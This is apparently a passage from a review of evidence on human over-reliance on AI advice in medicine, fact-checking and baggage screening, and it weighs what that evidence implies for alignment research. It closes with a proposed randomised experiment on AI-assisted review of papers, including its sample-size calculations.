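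| Fact-checking | Known in advance | AI, which passes on doubtful sentences | Better overall, worse on doubtful sentences | Evidence, verdicts or both | Yes, in some groups | Assisted, and unaided in a later round |
| Reviewing code and papers | Known in advance for planted errors; otherwise late or never | Usually the AI | Finds more planted bugs, raises more false alarms | Criticisms or answers | Less often as automated review spreads | Mostly assisted |
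| Judging research proposals | Only after someone runs the project | Each separately | Worse | A preference | Yes, throughout | Unaided only |
| Safety assessments | Possibly only after deployment | Increasingly the AI | Unknown | Findings and conclusions | Less often as people hand over work | Neither |

The last two rows are the closest to the hardest parts of alignment research, but nobody has measured AI-assisted performance in either. Claims about how AI affects that work are currently based on evidence from the other six rows.

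### Findings that should carry over

People in very different jobs accept wrong advice that reads well. Doctors did so when using chatbots, crowd workers when checking facts, and law students, to a lesser extent, when working with court files. Because the finding recurs across such different tasks, it probably doesn't depend on anything specific to medicine.

Sánchez suggests a reason that would apply to research too. A mark on a mammogram points to one spot, which the radiologist can then examine. A chatbot's diagnosis is a conclusion, and checking it takes much the same reasoning as reaching it alone. In alignment research, "this line counts refusals as honest answers" is like the mark, because a researcher can check it by reading the line, while "this training method reduces deception" is like the diagnosis. If Sánchez is right, researchers should benefit most when AI points to something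 they can check directly, and be most at risk from its errors when it gives them a conclusion.

Sánchez presents this as an untested hypothesis, and part of the case for it has weakened. The review found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, Goh's. Other trials have found a benefit, including the simulated consultations by Cusacovich and colleagues. So conclusions, like marks, can help people, at least when the AI is good. The part of the case about risk still seems sound.

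Fluent advice may also discourage people from admitting they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice was wrong and people had a reason to be accurate. That would matter in research review, where "I can't tell whether this control is adequate" is often the most useful thing a reviewer can write, because it prompts someone to check.

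Expertise will probably protect alignment researchers no better than it protects doctors. Even the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment gave mostly wrong ratings when the AI's suggestion was wrong. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave their own independent estimate a weight of 0.55 and the AI's a weight of 0.44 in their final estimates. They moved towards the AI whether or not this made them more accurate. The researchers in TASTE had at most four years of experience in AI safety, so they had little time to build whatever protection experience gives.

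How a system presents its advice should matter in alignment research too. Fact-checkers did best when the system showed them evidence without a verdict, but only until they had gained practice, so a team can't simply copy the format that worked best in someone else's experiment.

The benefits seen in medicine may carry over too. In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients that Sánchez cites, AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. A model that flags suspicious lines of code could plausibly help a researcher in the same way. Sánchez also notes that the evidence of benefit in medicine comes from large trials and the evidence of harm from small or weaker studies. This may be because researchers usually design trials to detect benefits. Either way, the clinical studies are a better guide to the kinds of mistake people make with AI than to how much harm those mistakes do.

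### Findings that may not

The possible loss of skill among Polish endoscopists is a poor model for how AI might affect alignment researchers. An endoscopist has to notice a small growth as the camera passes, so a brief lapse of attention is enough to miss it for good. A researcher can reread a transcript, search it for a phrase or return to it the next morning. If AI weakens researchers' judgment, the process is more likely to resemble what happened to the Finnish accountants, who stopped thinking about parts of the job that the software did for them.

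Participants in the clinical experiments also knew what to look for. Dratsch's radiologists rated each mammogram on a standard scale, and Goh's doctors listed plausible diagnoses. A reviewer of an alignment paper has no comparable list of possible faults. She might need to spot one that nobody has thought of before, such as that the model could recognise the test from a file name. AI could help her by suggesting faults she would never have considered, or hinder her by giving her a list that feels complete. Accuracy scores on a fixed scale can't show which happens more often.

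### Slow feedback and time to check

Alignment researchers are worst off when it comes to feedback. Most people learn when to trust an AI by finding out when it was wrong, but researchers may never find out that an alignment result was false. Bowkis and colleagues compare this with psychology, where researchers also find it hard to confirm their hypotheses and errors last longer than in physics. They warn that most alignment research could be wrong at a given moment without anyone being able to tell.

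Even fast feedback may not be enough if each person sees only a little of it. Hundreds of American hospitals used a commercial system that predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone tested it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Sánchez points out that doctors met the alerts one patient at a time, so they couldn't see the overall pattern. A researcher who uses a model to review her own experiments has much the same problem, and she also rarely finds out whether the model was right.

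Outcome measures can also mislead people if they track the wrong thing. Sánchez describes an algorithm that chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. Hospitals spent less on Black patients who were equally ill, so the algorithm passed over many who needed help. It predicted costs accurately, and the people using it couldn't see the mistake. Alignment researchers run the same risk when they use proxies such as honesty tests.

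A doctor in a clinic has only minutes to decide, but an alignment researcher has more time and can usually run the experiment again. Rerunning the same code can expose a lucky result but not a bug, which will produce the same wrong number both times. To catch the bug, someone has to rebuild the experiment from its description. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a researcher who tried this for 255 machine-learning papers, using only the text, and succeeded with 63.5% of them.

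Agents should make rebuilding much less work, but an agent may misread the description in the same way as the agent that wrote the original code. The same review cites a panel of nine AI judges whose errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth only about two independent votes. Rebuilding with a different developer's model, or having a person write the few lines that compute the score, would give a more independent check.

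Alignment researchers also expect models to make mistakes, and many of them study deception. This probably makes some difference, but a reviewer can know that a model is sometimes wrong without knowing which outputs are wrong. The evidence from other groups isn't encouraging either. The fact-checkers had warnings and the doctors in Qazi's first trial had training, but both groups still accepted many errors.

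### Answering before seeing the advice

One precaution is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two similar designs with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

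Buçinca and colleagues use the term *cognitive forcing* for three designs that are meant to make people think before accepting an AI's advice. In the first, people answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise their answer. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

| | Found the right ingredient, all meals | Found it when the AI was wrong |
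|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| AI suggestion with explanation | 56% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing designs | 57% | 27% |

The forcing designs recovered nearly half of the accuracy that people lost when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse than they would have alone. Overall accuracy barely changed, so the designs must also have led people to reject some good advice. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works best. People also gave the worst ratings to the designs that protected them most, so few people may use the practice if a team makes it optional.

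Experts behaved somewhat differently in *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), where nineteen veterinary radiologists each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Those who answered before seeing the AI's answers agreed with it less often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and they rarely changed their answers afterward. The AI was more accurate than they were, so some of their disagreement was mistaken. But radiologists who saw the AI's answers from the start were only marginally more accurate, because they also accepted more of its errors.

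In *Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026), answering before consulting the AI made people use it more. The 130 participants tried two well-known puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. Those who answered first and then had access to ChatGPT got 67% right, compared with 49% for those who had it from the start and 33% for those without it. They also asked ChatGPT about twice as many questions as those who had it from the start. ChatGPT's answers were always correct, so anything that led people to consult it would have raised their scores. The result shows that answering first can reduce under-reliance, but not whether it helps people catch the AI's errors.

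Medical trials add little support for having people record their own answer before seeing the AI's. The doctors in Everett's trial scored about the same whether they consulted the AI before or after making their own diagnosis, and Chanda's doctors often gave up right answers they had just recorded. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give language models, cites work in which designs meant to force users to think for themselves made automation bias worse. Slowing down also can't supply missing knowledge, which Sánchez says contributes to diagnostic errors about as much as bias does.

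Answering before seeing the AI's output added little time in these experiments. Fogliato's radiologists took no longer when they answered first. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, where cases lasted ten to twelve minutes, doctors took about a minute longer per case, or a minute and a half if they followed the instructions fully. An alignment researcher who now starts with an AI summary would need much more extra time, because she would have to read the paper first.

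Recording a verdict before the AI's review would still be worthwhile for the decisions that matter most, because it gives a team a running measure of its unaided performance. The experiments didn't test this benefit, and almost nobody in alignment research has such a measure at present.

### Planting errors in routine work

Airports have the longest experience with planted errors. Screeners almost never see a real bomb in the X-ray images of bags they search, and people are more likely to miss a target when it is rare. Many airports therefore use *threat image projection*, software that occasionally inserts a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener learns at once whether they caught it, and the airport records how many each person catches.

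Planted targets seem to help people find real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls. Only one display in ten contained a T, and the students received no feedback. When the researchers added 50 displays that each contained a T and gave feedback on those, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays without raising more false alarms. Becker and colleagues also list several remedies that failed in earlier studies, including filming the searchers and making them wait before answering.

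The benefit was narrow, however. In a second experiment, students looked for both Ts and Os and improved mainly on the letter the researchers planted more often. Eye-tracking suggested that planted targets drew students' eyes towards similar shapes without making them search more of the display. A team that planted only coding bugs might therefore get better at finding bugs but not at noticing a missing control group.

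Planted errors also have to look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found that about one planted image in six looked artificial, for example because a bomb seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. The effect on results was small, as they estimated that screeners at the airport they studied missed 11.7% of planted threats with the poorly aligned images included and 12.8% without them.

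Convincing errors in research papers take more work to create, and even Litvak did not check all 100 by hand. Publishing the errors also makes them useless for later tests, so a team would keep needing new ones.

Scoring individuals requires many planted errors. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling results over time and using a large library of representative items. If a researcher catches 15 of 20 planted errors, her true detection rate could plausibly be from about 51% to 91%. A team that pooled 60 errors and caught 45 would know its rate to within about 11 percentage points, which is enough to notice a large decline.

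Planting errors also makes reviewers spend time on invented faults, and they may resent the test if managers use it to rank them. A planted error that nobody removes could end up in a real result, so the team would need a protected list of every planted error and an automatic check that all are gone before anyone uses the work.

### Practising without the AI

Pilots practise flying by hand because the autopilot may disconnect when they need it most. The US Federal Aviation Administration has encouraged airlines to promote manual flying since 2013. In a simulator experiment that Casner and colleagues published in 2014, 16 airline pilots had mostly kept their ability to control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking involved, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

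If research is similar to flying, an alignment researcher who stops writing code may still remember how to write it but become slower to suspect that a result is wrong. Practice should then focus on finding faults. But the comparison is imperfect, because pilots practise for the rare occasions when the automation stops, whereas researchers need their judgment to check AI that is working normally.

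There is little direct evidence that unaided practice preserves judgment. The Polish endoscopists' detection rate fell even though they still did plenty of work without AI. Fact-checkers in the study by Jain and colleagues became more accurate between rounds, but practice is only one possible reason. Sánchez suggests regular audits of how well doctors perform without assistance, but says the idea still needs testing.

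Two hours of practice without AI would take up 5% of a 40-hour week, and researchers who dislike it might treat the sessions as a chore. Practice also teaches little if nobody knows the right answers. Planting errors in a short paper would solve that problem, because a researcher who reviewed it alone could then learn which ones she had missed. Her scores would also show whether her unaided performance was changing.

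### The missing study

None of this replaces a direct test. A search found no completed experiment on how AI help changes alignment researchers' ability to find errors in papers, though it may have missed one.

In the experiment, researchers could review alignment papers that each contain one planted error serious enough to change the conclusion. The experimenters would randomly assign each researcher to one of three groups.

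- The first group works without AI.
- The second receives an AI review that identifies the planted error.
- The third receives a review of the same length and tone that misses the error and approves the faulty step.

Each researcher lists the faults they find and can answer "I can't tell". Graders who don't know which group a researcher was in then decide whether each list includes the planted error. They also count false criticisms, because a researcher who objects to everything would otherwise score well.

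The group without AI, which Qazi's first trial lacked, is essential. The gap between the first and third groups would measure over-reliance. The errors the second group still missed would measure under-reliance.

Suppose that researchers catch 75% of the errors alone and the experimenters want to be able to detect a fall to 60% with flawed help. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size. The number of judgments each group needs is

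*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.60 × 0.40) / (0.75 − 0.60)² ≈ 150.

This assumes every judgment is independent, but a careful researcher will tend to do well on all her papers. If each person reviews *m* papers and the correlation between her results is *ρ*, the number of judgments must be multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With six papers each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.5. Each group then needs 225 judgments, or about 38 researchers, for a total of 114 researchers.

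Other assumptions give different numbers.

| Change to the plan | Researchers per group |
|---|---|
| None | 38 |
| Correction for making two comparisons with the group without AI | 46 |
| Only three of the six papers contain errors | 60 |
| Correlation of 0.3 instead of 0.1 | 63 |
| Fall of 7.5 points instead of 15 | 142 |

The 75% baseline may be too high, since *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that human reviewers find fewer errors than people commonly assume. A lower baseline would not necessarily require more judgments, because detecting a fall from 40% to 25% takes exactly the same number.

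Including some papers without errors would be worth recruiting extra reviewers, because reviewers who know that every paper contains an error will search harder than they would at work.

At an hour per paper, the basic version would take 684 hours of reviewing, which would cost about $103,000 at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid. Recruiting 114 alignment researchers could be harder than raising the money, since TASTE used ten and Chen's team recruited 28.

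If every researcher reviewed two papers under each condition, the study would need only about 68 people, because each person's reviews could be compared across conditions. But someone who noticed a bad AI review might distrust the good ones that followed, so the three-group version would give a clearer answer.

The results could also show whether AI help is worthwhile overall. Suppose sound help raised the share of errors caught to 90% and flawed help lowered it to 60%. With an AI reviewer that finds 71% of errors, like the best one in Litvak's test, researchers would catch about 81%, compared with 75% when working alone. This estimate would be somewhat too high if the AI tended to miss the same errors that people find hard. The experiment would not measure deskilling unless the researchers came back months later for another round without AI.

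A few projects come close. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a large AI conference's trial of AI-written reviews. The organisers inserted errors into papers to test the AI and surveyed the people involved, who preferred its reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. The organisers concluded that the best way to combine AI and human reviewers needs further study. Bowkis and colleagues propose having non-experts use agents to solve problems from finished research, while varying how the team reviews its work.

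*Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the nearest match, a pilot that had not yet been run. Fifty students from one laboratory will each complete a review and lock it. Some will then receive AI feedback, and the others will keep working alone for the same time. The researchers plan to count the major problems students find, the false ones they raise and the good judgments they abandon. Comparing the two groups would separate the effect of the feedback from that of a second look, which Chanda's trial could not do. To measure over-reliance as well, the pilot would need a third group whose feedback is deliberately wrong.
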